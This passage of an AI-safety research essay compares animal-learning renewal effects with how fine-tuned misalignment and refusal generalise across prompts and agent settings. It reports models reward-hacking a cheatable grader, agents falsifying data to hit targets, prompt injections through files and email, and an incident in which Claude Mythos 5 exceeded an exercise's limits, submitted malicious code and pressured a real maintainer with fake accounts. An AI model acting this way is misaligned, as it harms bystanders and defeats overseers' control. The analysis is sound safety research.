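| Saxena | Finance | Tags around the answer | 21.25% | 13.75% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Finance | Unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Finance | Future date | 60.8% | 40.3% |
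| Zhao and colleagues | Finance | Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Finance | Session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |

Taken alone, Saxena's medical result suggests that a cue confines misalignment almost perfectly to prompts that include it. With financial advice, both studies found that much of the misalignment also appeared without the cue, so the subject of the advice seems to matter too. Saxena suggests that harmful financial advice is harder to isolate because ideas about risk and investment are spread throughout a model's general knowledge. In the finance experiments, the unusual persona confined misalignment better than the session number did, perhaps because a persona, unlike a session number, changes how a model should answer.

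Saxena also argues that models respond to the meaning of the cue. When the tag instruction was reworded, misalignment in a Qwen model fell from 21.8% to between 10% and 11.2%, still well above the rate without the instruction. But the reworded instructions named the same tags, so the model could have recognised those words rather than the meaning.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a simple account of how a fine-tuned behaviour might spread to other prompts. Each correction would be split between a feature present in every prompt, such as the default persona, and one present only under the training prompt, as it is between the tone and the box. If the shared feature takes a fraction *s* of each correction, the behaviour reaches full strength under the training prompt and a fraction *s* of full strength under all others.

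When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. On this account, *s* was about 0.7. Nothing in the training data discouraged goblins under other prompts, so training did not make the behaviour depend only on the local feature.

Supplying that reason should make the lesson local, and it did. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers under the default prompt:

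total loss = error on the new behaviour + change from the original model under the default prompt

They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With the penalty, goblins appeared in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt but only 4.5% under the other prompts, even though the penalty applied to just one of them. In the simple picture, the default prompt now provides evidence that the shared feature should not produce goblins, so that feature's weight falls towards zero and the local feature produces them instead. In the rat calculation, time in the box without shocks likewise lowers the box's weight.

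The penalty had a different result when Zhao and colleagues used a grader that could be cheated to reward Qwen3-4B for solving programming problems. Without the penalty, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. With the penalty, cheating almost disappeared under every prompt, including the training prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2% with the penalty, 45.4% without it and 38.0% before training. Here the penalty seems to have stopped the model from learning to cheat, rather than confining the cheating to the training prompt.

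In this picture, the number of contexts matters, as it did for extinction in several boxes, but their order does not. If the shared feature and each local feature learn at the same rate, a lesson taught in *n* contexts leaves the shared feature with *n*/(*n* + 1) of the total strength, which is half after one context and nine tenths after nine. Pretraining would benefit from its variety in this way.

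## Insecure-code training followed by training on good behaviour

A developer can try to repair a broadly misaligned model with further training on good behaviour. If the bad behaviour came from training on code and the good examples are ordinary chat, the repair follows the ABA design. The model learns bad behaviour in code and good behaviour in chat, and a test with code-like prompts returns it to the first context. Dubiński and colleagues ran this experiment in April 2026. Some bad behaviour survived the repair, but it appeared almost entirely when a prompt resembled the code data. They call this conditional misalignment.

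### From code to chat and back

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure-code dataset. In separate runs, they then trained the models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of good chat, with requests from a public dataset and answers written by GPT-4.1. They tested every model on the eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment, asking each question 100 times with no system prompt and 100 times with a code-like one. With the code-like prompt, the model had to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string (a piece of text inside a program).

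A separate model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The researchers excluded answers that contained substantial code, so a model could not count as misaligned just for writing insecure code.

Misalignment fell under both kinds of prompt as the number of good examples rose. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. Under the code-like prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for plain questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the code-like prompt.

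The 0.41% rate represents at most about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, each answered 100 times in each of three training runs), compared with about one for the plain questions. Most of the effect came from two of the eight questions. Even if all of it had, the rate on those two would average only 1.6%.

The pattern recurred elsewhere. After training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to plain questions but gave some under the code-like prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1, from a different developer, still gave some misaligned answers under that prompt even after about 43,000 good examples. Results were similar when the good examples came from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions.

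GPT-4.1 also gave more misaligned answers when prompts contained other reminders of code, such as a question placed inside a small web application or presented as a variable to fill in. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer had an effect too, so the prompt did not need to copy the layout of the training data.

### How much of the bad behaviour returned

In Bouton and King's experiment, rats that returned to the first box were at first as afraid as rats that had never undergone extinction. GPT-4o's misalignment returned far less. When Dubiński and colleagues trained the model on a mixture containing 90% insecure code, 25.0% of its answers were misaligned under the same code-like prompt. If the rate after insecure code alone was similar, the chat training removed more than 98% of the misalignment in a context that the chat examples never included. This is close to the opposite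 of what the analogy predicts.

Misalignment was already partly tied to context before any repair. In the original insecure-code experiment, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 20% on plain prompts and 65% on prompts that evoked code. After the chat training, the ratio between the two rates was larger, at about ten to one instead of three to one, but the gap had shrunk from 45 percentage points to less than half a point. Whether the repair made misalignment more dependent on context therefore depends partly on whether one measures the ratio or the gap.

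The order of training is less clear than in an experiment with rats, because GPT-4o had learned to behave well before its training on insecure code. It therefore learned good behaviour, then bad, then good again. This resembles the history of Nelson's EIE rats, which learned that a tone meant food, then no food, then food again. The chat examples may have restored an old and widely practised behaviour instead of teaching a new one, which would help explain why they worked so well under code-like prompts.

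### Training on both at once

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the insecure code and the good chat data into a single dataset, instead of training on one after the other. Context had a much larger effect with the mixed dataset.

| Model | Plain questions, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Code-like prompt, 20% insecure code | Code-like prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
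| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even 5% insecure code produced some misalignment under the code-like prompt. Increasing the share from 20% to 90% made little difference for GPT-4o. On some questions, including the one about a wish, more insecure code reduced misalignment. Extra training runs confirmed that the dip on the wish question was not noise. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same overall pattern. The pattern also held when DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on bad security advice instead of insecure code, with a request to explain things to a complete beginner as the cue.

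When GPT-4o was trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code, its rate under the code-like prompt was 54 times its rate after training on insecure code and then on 10,000 chats. The share of insecure code does not explain this difference, because it was larger in the sequential experiment, where the 6,000 insecure-code examples made up about 38% of the training across both stages.

One explanation is contrast within the mixture, where code prompts always came with bad answers and chat prompts with good ones, so the prompt's format reliably predicted which kind of answer would follow throughout training. Another is recency, since a model trained on the mixture is trained on insecure code until the end, while in the sequential experiment 10,000 chats follow the last insecure example.

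The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows how much difference between sequential and mixed training to expect from error correction alone. Suppose every prompt has a shared feature, code prompts also have a code feature, and chat prompts also have a chat feature. The features' weights have the same learning rate, and the target is 1 for bad behaviour and 0 for good. Training on code raises the shared and code weights to 0.5 each. Training on chat then lowers the shared and chat weights by 0.25 each. Mixed training, in small steps from zero, reaches different weights that fit both kinds of example.

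| | Code, then chat | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of shared feature | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Weight of code feature | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Weight of chat feature | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Prediction for a plain chat question | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction for a chat question with a code-like prompt | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Prediction in a new format | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The rule correctly predicts more bad behaviour under the code-like prompt after mixed training, but only a third more. These predictions are not percentages of misaligned answers, so they need not match exactly, but a factor of 54 suggests the calculation leaves out something important. Code and chat may share more features in a real model than in this calculation. Training on chat would then also weaken the features that support bad behaviour in code, and in mixed training the next insecure-code example would strengthen them again.

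### Poisoned fish and matched questions

Code and chat differ in many ways at once, but in the recipe experiment the harmful and harmless examples differed mainly in whether the dish contained fish. Dubiński and colleagues wrote a sea-themed version of each test question. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry" and 1.4% of the time when asked about a seafood dinner party with historical figures. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary version of either question.

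GPT-4o's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was also unchanged, so a developer using standard tests would have found nothing wrong. GPT-4.1 kept the two subjects apart less well, giving misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions with only 10% poisoned recipes.

Changing the subject of a question can change a model's answers regardless of what it has learned. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, controlled for this in Qwen2.5-7B by adding an unrelated sentence about everyday life before some questions. After training on the same recipe mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of plain questions, 7.5% with an everyday sentence and 17.8% with a sentence about the sea, so the theme of the sentence mattered. But a sentence about cooking raised the rate further, to 25.3%, even though four fifths of the recipes were harmless. If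 the model had relied only on what separated the harmful recipes from the rest, the sea sentence should have raised the rate more than the cooking sentence.

The insecure-code result did not replicate in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on insecure code barely misaligned the model, so there was little misalignment for a code-like prompt to bring back.

### Good answers in the harmful context

If contrast links bad behaviour to its context, good answers in that context should weaken the link. Mai and Kaczér tested this with 5,400 examples of bad advice on security, law or medicine. They mixed in good answers to unrelated requests, equal to 20% of the bad data. In some versions, half of these good examples were copies of the other half, with the same answers but with a sentence about the user's situation added to the request. That sentence came either from the bad-advice data or from everyday chats. For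 example, a user might mention a flood of security alerts and then ask about a character's Instagram account.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when a broad test question came with a sentence about the subject of the bad advice.

| Good examples added | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Unrelated requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
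| Half copied unchanged | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half copied with everyday sentences | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half copied with sentences from the bad-advice data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Copying the examples unchanged did not help, so the improvement came from the added sentences. Sentences from the bad-advice data worked best, as the contrast explanation predicts. However, everyday sentences produced about three quarters of that improvement, even though they had no link to law, medicine or security. The model may have learned that a personal remark before a request goes with bad advice, whatever the remark is about. In Peschken and colleagues' work with pigeons, too, the context that affected behaviour was not quite the one an experimenter would have named.

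The everyday sentences also resemble extinction in several boxes, since they put good behaviour in more varied surroundings. The added examples mostly stopped the habit of giving bad advice from spreading to other questions, but the models still gave bad advice on at least 92% of direct requests for advice in the original subject. Much of the bad behaviour that remained under the cue was also close to the original habit, because the models often ignored the question and gave bad advice about the situation in the added sentence.

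Contrast within the fine-tuning data isn't always necessary, though. Saxena's medical models trained only on harmful advice, yet their misalignment depended on the tag instruction. Across three models, misalignment with the instruction was 12.2–22.8%, and adding good medical advice without the tags hardly changed it (11.8–21.8%). Without the instruction, misalignment never exceeded 1.0% in either case. The models had already learned to answer ordinary requests well, and that earlier training may have supplied the contrast. If so, contrast can work across stages of training as well as within one, and the order of the stages may still matter.

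### Good behaviour in a third context

Dubiński and colleagues tested models with plain questions, which resemble the chats used to train good behaviour, or with prompts that resemble the insecure code. The plain questions test whether good behaviour persists in the context where it was trained, and the code-like prompts test whether it carries over to the context of the insecure-code training. Neither type of prompt tests the models in a third context that differs from both kinds of training.

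Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to an ABC test in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 kinds of prompt. They taught a model bad behaviour on one kind, then good behaviour on one kind, in every combination, and tested it on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects. For example, a model might learn to give harmful medical advice, then learn to summarise sports articles properly, and then be tested on something else.

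In most combinations, misalignment fell to nearly zero, and the task used for the good examples made little difference. The bad behaviour had depended more on the task, and was usually strongest when the test task matched the training task. In these experiments, therefore, the behaviour learned second generalised better than the behaviour learned first. This contradicts the analogy's second prediction and the Rescorla–Wagner calculation, which predicts a small amount of bad behaviour in a new format.

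This evidence is not decisive, for two reasons. The models had already learned good behaviour before the experiment began, so it was not really new when they were trained on it after the insecure code. Also, all 12 kinds of prompt were ordinary chat requests, which may be too similar to count as different contexts, as with the two rooms that Raeder and colleagues used for people with spider phobia.

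Trained good behaviour can also generalise to contexts where it is harmful. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on answers that were appropriate in one context, then testing them where the same behaviour was inappropriate. Misalignment on questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Since the training examples were all appropriate in their own context, the harm came from late learning that was not tied closely enough to that context.

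### What a full renewal experiment would add

The most useful addition to the code-and-chat study would be a group that learns good behaviour in the code format. Bouton and King had a similar group, the rats that lost their fear in the same box where they had acquired it. Without such a group, the 0.41% measured under the code-like prompt might be what remains after 10,000 good examples in any format. If the code group also ended near 0.41% under that prompt, the change of context would have had no effect.

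A second comparison group should spend the later stage training on something neutral, such as translation, because any further training may weaken the effects of the insecure-code training. Researchers would also need to test every group in plain, code-like and new formats both before and after this stage. Otherwise they could mistake a difference that already existed for renewal.

Testing the effect of order would still require swapping both the order of the lessons and their formats. Even then, every group would start with the good behaviour that a finished model such as GPT-4o has already learned. Using an invented word such as "velmar" would avoid this problem.

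The examples must match in length as well as number. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again. An experimenter who had not checked the lengths could have mistaken an effect of long answers for an effect of training order.

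The third context needs checking too, because a prompt can resemble the original context in unexpected ways. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt. They nearly always did under the training prompt, and often did under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A test format that seems new to a researcher could also share a few words with the first round of training.

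Finally, the experiment needs enough misaligned answers to compare. At a rate near 0.4%, 800 answers from one model would include only about three. Each group would need tens of thousands of answers, or an initial behaviour that later training removes less thoroughly.

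## Safety training given in chat and tested in agents

When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests in conversation and then connect it to tools, they are informally testing for renewal. A tool is a function, such as sending an email or running a command, that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. Another program carries out the call and returns the result. A model that works this way is called an agent. If refusal is tied to chat, we would expect the model to do things as an agent that it would refuse to help with in conversation.

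Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLAWSAFETY* that a model that is safe in chat is not necessarily safe as an agent. They tested five models as personal assistants with access to files, email and the web. In each of 120 scenarios, the user asked for ordinary office work, but a workspace file, an email or a web page contained instructions from an attacker. The attacks succeeded in 40.0% of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75.0% with GPT-5.1, and the other three models fell in between.

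These figures can't show how much less safe the models were as agents than in chat, because the study had no chat condition. The users also made no harmful requests. The attacks tested whether a model could recognise instructions it should not trust, which is a different skill from refusing a harmful request.

Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 in two other agent frameworks (the programs that connect a model to its tools), where attacks succeeded slightly more often (45.8% and 48.6%). They conclude that safety depends on the framework as well as the model. But these results seem to come from a smaller set of scenarios, and differences of this size could easily be chance. The full set has 40 scenarios for each of the three kinds of attack, and the success rates for attacks through web pages in these two frameworks (33.3% and 20.8%) are possible with 24 scenarios but not with 40.

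### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made the comparison that *CLAWSAFETY* lacks. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools. They used fixed rules to mark a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected patient data or left out a required approval. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

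| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 14% |

Refusal in chat was a poor predictor of what a model would do with tools. Qwen made an unsafe tool call for more than half of the requests it had refused. Llama's refusals were more informative, since it was half as likely to make an unsafe call when it had refused the request.

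Gupta and colleagues treat the fourth column as their main measure of how often refusal fails to carry over, but it leaves out requests that a model went along with in chat and handled safely with tools. Overall, only Qwen was much less safe with tools than in chat. Mistral, Gemma and Command R made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. For Gemma, the rates were 17.2% and 36.7%.

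That comparison is also imperfect, because a model can fail to refuse a harmful request without causing harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 46.0% of harmful requests in direct prompting, yet 2.7% of the requests succeeded. A model can also avoid unsafe calls without being cautious. Command R used tools for 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so part of its good record comes from using tools less often.

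The two versions of each request also differed in wording. The chat versions never mentioned tools, while the tool versions named the ones to use. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates some of these changes, using requests from AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks. Describing the model as an agent without giving it tools changed the refusal rate little, from 97.1% to 99.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 94.1% to 96.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal fell when the prompt included tools, and fell further when the model was also expected to act. For these models, the relevant change of context seems to be the tools and the instruction to use them, not the role of agent.

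Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause in their models' internal activity. In each model, they found a direction that separated harmful from harmless chat requests. Activity along this direction was weaker in four of the five models when the prompt included tools. In all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls. When a safe run was compared with an unsafe one, the unsafe run had weaker activity 76% to 86% of the time.

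In Bouton's formula, this looks like a fall in *b*, the strength with which the context activates what the model learned in safety training. However, when Gupta and colleagues restored the activity to its level in chat, between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped using the tool altogether. In Qwen, which had the largest gap, removing the direction made the model refuse more in chat. The direction may partly reflect how harmful a request seems, so the weaker activity could mean that the model had more trouble recognising harm in the tool version.

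An agent framework can also change behaviour unrelated to safety. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* compared agents built for scientific work with the same models prompted directly. One of them, DrugAgent, raised the success rate of harmful requests by 70 percentage points, but also lowered accuracy on a test of difficult science questions by 34 points. Because DrugAgent disrupted ordinary answers this much, its result is weak evidence that refusal in particular is tied to chat.

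### Fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks

Developers often fine-tune models to make them better agents, and this can weaken the models' safety even when every training example is harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained models on successful examples of web browsing or coding, then gave them harmful browsing and coding tasks. The table shows results before and after the fine-tuning.

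| Model | Type of task | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
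| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

All the models completed more harmful tasks after the fine-tuning, but some of the increase comes from greater skill. Before fine-tuning, GLM and Qwen refused only 3.2% of the harmful web tasks and completed fewer than a third, so they apparently tried and failed at most of the rest. After fine-tuning, Qwen completed four times as many harmful web tasks, even though it also refused more of them. Llama shows the clearest loss of refusal, and Gemini shows a similar loss on code.

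The fine-tuned Llama could still refuse, and it refused every harmful web task when Hahm and colleagues started its answers with "I can't". But this prefix also cut its success on harmless web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%, so it may have forced refusals without restoring any judgement about harm. On code, the prefix raised refusal of harmful tasks only from 2.6% to 11.1%.

These results suggest an explanation for unsafe agents other than renewal. In renewal, the response learned first returns. But Hahm and colleagues' models learned to refuse before they learned to complete agent tasks, so completing a harmful task could be a result of their more recent training.

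The same doubt applies to Gupta and colleagues' models, even if they had little training as agents. A model with only pretraining would seldom respond to a request with a correctly formatted tool call, so following instructions in this way also comes from fine-tuning. When a model refuses in chat but makes the harmful call with tools, its fine-tuned instruction-following has carried over better than its fine-tuned refusal. The order of pretraining and fine-tuning can't explain that difference.

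### Two data tasks with different roles

Behaviour can also vary greatly from one agent task to another. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which honest work would miss a performance target. Each model took up to 50 steps, working with files and commands. A panel of other models judged whether the model had deliberately broken a rule to reach the target, for example by falsifying data.

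In two of the tasks, the model had to analyse experimental data, check whether the results met a statistical threshold and write a report. In one, the model was an assistant preparing a journal submission, and the judges found misconduct in 66.7% of runs. The other involved an application to renew a research grant, and the judges found misconduct in 4.5% of runs. With 12 models and two versions of each prompt, these percentages correspond to 16 of 24 runs and 1 of 22.

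The difference is too large to be chance, but Li and colleagues compared separate scenarios with similar actions, so the role was not the only thing that changed. Small differences in the files or checks might have made cheating easier or more tempting in one of the tasks. The tasks are also a single pair from a set of 40. A firmer test would keep every file the same and swap only the sentences describing the role. If the cheating rates still varied with the role, a developer could not assume that good behaviour in one office task would carry over to another.

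Even then, the result would not be stronger evidence for renewal than for ordinary sensitivity to instructions. A journal submission and a grant application are both very different from a chat in which a user asks for something dangerous, and nothing indicates which more closely resembles the models' safety training.

Most of the misconduct did not come from ignorance of the rules. When a model later judged its own work, it rated 247 of the 298 runs with misconduct (83%) as unethical. The judging prompt included a severity scale, which directed attention to possible violations. A model may recognise misconduct when asked to look for it, yet not consider whether its actions are unethical while working towards a target.

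### What Mythos 5 did and what it answered

A similar gap appeared in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

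According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products. It went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the model's actions. Long tasks can produce more text than a model can process at once, so the model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

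With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. It usually stopped only when the summary also contained a section with an instruction not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack.

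This is better controlled evidence about context than most comparisons of chat and agents, because the model's weights, the history and the facts were the same whether it answered a question or continued the task. Mythos 5's answers about harm did not determine what it did in the task.

Still, the question changed the context and also directed the model's attention to harm, which nothing in the ongoing task did. When models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question's wording. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in three models and was slight or absent in the others.

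Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Testing this would require details of how Anthropic trained the model. The experiment does not show that the safety training took place mainly in chat, or that the attack was a habit from pretraining. The model's answers may not come from safety training at all, because a model could identify an act as harmful without having learned not to do it.

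### Length, pressure and hidden harm

Length can't explain Gupta and colleagues' results or the gap in Mythos 5, although agent tasks are usually longer than chats and a model may lose track of its limits along the way. Gupta and colleagues' agents had no planning system or memory, and the test was whether the model answered a request with an unsafe call. Mythos 5 had the same summary in both conditions, so the gap didn't come from a longer history.

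However, as models progress through a task, they do seem more inclined to dismiss their situation as simulated. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after each step of the resumed attack, it increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Anthropic found something similar in September 2026 while investigating separate incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown single tool results from one incident, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident.

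Safety training may also fail in agents because they face more pressure to finish the task. In Gupta and colleagues' study, a standing instruction that encouraged efficient use of tools raised the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 49% in Mistral and from 8% to 18% in Command R. The share fell slightly or moderately in the other three models. Li and colleagues kept each task's files the same and compared a prompt that demanded the target result with one that only called it desirable. In 50 pairs of runs, the model misbehaved only under the demand, and in 30 it misbehaved only under the milder wording. The verdict was the same for both prompts in the other 393 pairs. Pressure in the prompt matters, but its effects are too mixed for it to explain the failures by itself. Pressure from rewards during training could matter more, but these comparisons don't measure it.

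Agent tasks can also hide harm by spreading it across steps that look innocent. This probably explains many of the successful attacks in *CLAWSAFETY*, where the harmful instruction sat among ordinary documents. It does not explain the Mythos 5 results well after the 16 additions, which made the harm explicit. It may partly explain the results of Gupta and colleagues. Their requests were openly harmful in both versions, but the tool versions asked for specific actions, and a model might find "retrieve this record" harder to recognise as harmful than a question about how to misuse records.

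Separate training for agent work is the hardest explanation to exclude. Hahm and colleagues come closest to isolating it, since they tested the same models on the same harmful tasks before and after such training. This comparison shows that the training can weaken safety in agents. A researcher would also have to measure refusal in chat before and after the training to find out whether the loss is confined to agents. If refusal fell equally in chat and in agents, the training would have weakened it in general, not made it more dependent on context.

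### Adding agent tasks to safety training

If refusal fails in agents because models learned it only in chat, safety training that includes agent tasks should help, much as extinction in several boxes can reduce fear in new ones. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's September investigation, in which it took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it with additional tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some tasks of this kind give the model a job that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and reward it only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

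Anthropic then ran this copy and the released Mythos 5 through 12 simulated agent scenarios, five times each. A grader scored them from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, such as explaining away a rule or a sign that a target was real. The median score was 6 at the point where the two versions split, and fell to 4 in the released model and 2 in the copy with the additional tasks. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made models lazy, and now calls that decision a mistake.

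The improvement is encouraging, but the comparison has several limits. The scores measure how a model reasons, not how often it causes harm. The released version was also trained with a new penalty for unnecessary questions, which could account for part of the difference. Most importantly for the analogy, Anthropic did not report a matching test in chat or a version given the same amount of extra safety training in chat, so the additional tasks may have helped because they were agent tasks or because any further safety training would have helped. Plaut's safety training used agent tasks from the start and also produced more careful behaviour on new tasks of the same kind, but it had no chat-trained comparison group either.

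Anthropic's newer models behave much better in tests like AISI's. In 100 simulated scenarios based on the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks that improved training tasks made the newer models' reasoning less biased. But these models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of alignment (whether they would behave as intended). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

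Signs that a task is a test could act as a context. A model that learned restraint in artificial tasks might show it only when a task looks artificial. Its results would then improve in every simulation, including those designed to check whether safety training had carried over to agents.

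## Desired behaviour taught during pretraining

Adding agent tasks to safety training makes it more varied, but it still happens after pretraining. If behaviour learned first carries over to new contexts better than behaviour learned later, teaching good behaviour during pretraining should make models more robust. Several groups tried this in 2026, with mixed results.

### Text about well-behaved AI

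In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model later behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen documents, a stage called midtraining.

The baseline model was trained on the ordinary text. A second model was trained on the same text after a filter removed about 9% of it, consisting of documents about AI and documents that portrayed other intelligent non-human characters negatively. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents, written in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, described AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

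The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503.

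All four models then received the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on questions with matching documents.

| Change to the pretraining text | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 9% |
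| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 21% |

The figures after fine-tuning come from tests with a system prompt that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless. Without that prompt, the rate was 35% for the baseline and 13% for the model trained with added text about well-behaved AI. The added text also helped on the questions without matching documents, where the rates with the prompt were 31% and 7%. Tice and colleagues could afford to train each model only once, but a gap of 25 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

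This is good evidence that a lesson from pretraining can survive fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that it can withstand fine-tuning that opposes it. The safety examples in the fine-tuning data mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the artificial documents concerned deception and the pursuit of power. The fine-tuning may have left the earlier lesson intact because it taught little about the same choices.

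*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a lack of contrast in later training data could be mistaken for an advantage of learning something first. The researchers tracked the opinions that models expressed on topics such as immigration during two stages of fine-tuning. The first stage, on example answers, largely set the opinions, and the second, on pairs of better and worse answers, rarely changed them. But the two answers in each pair usually expressed similar values. When the researchers made those values clearly different, the second stage did change the models' opinions.

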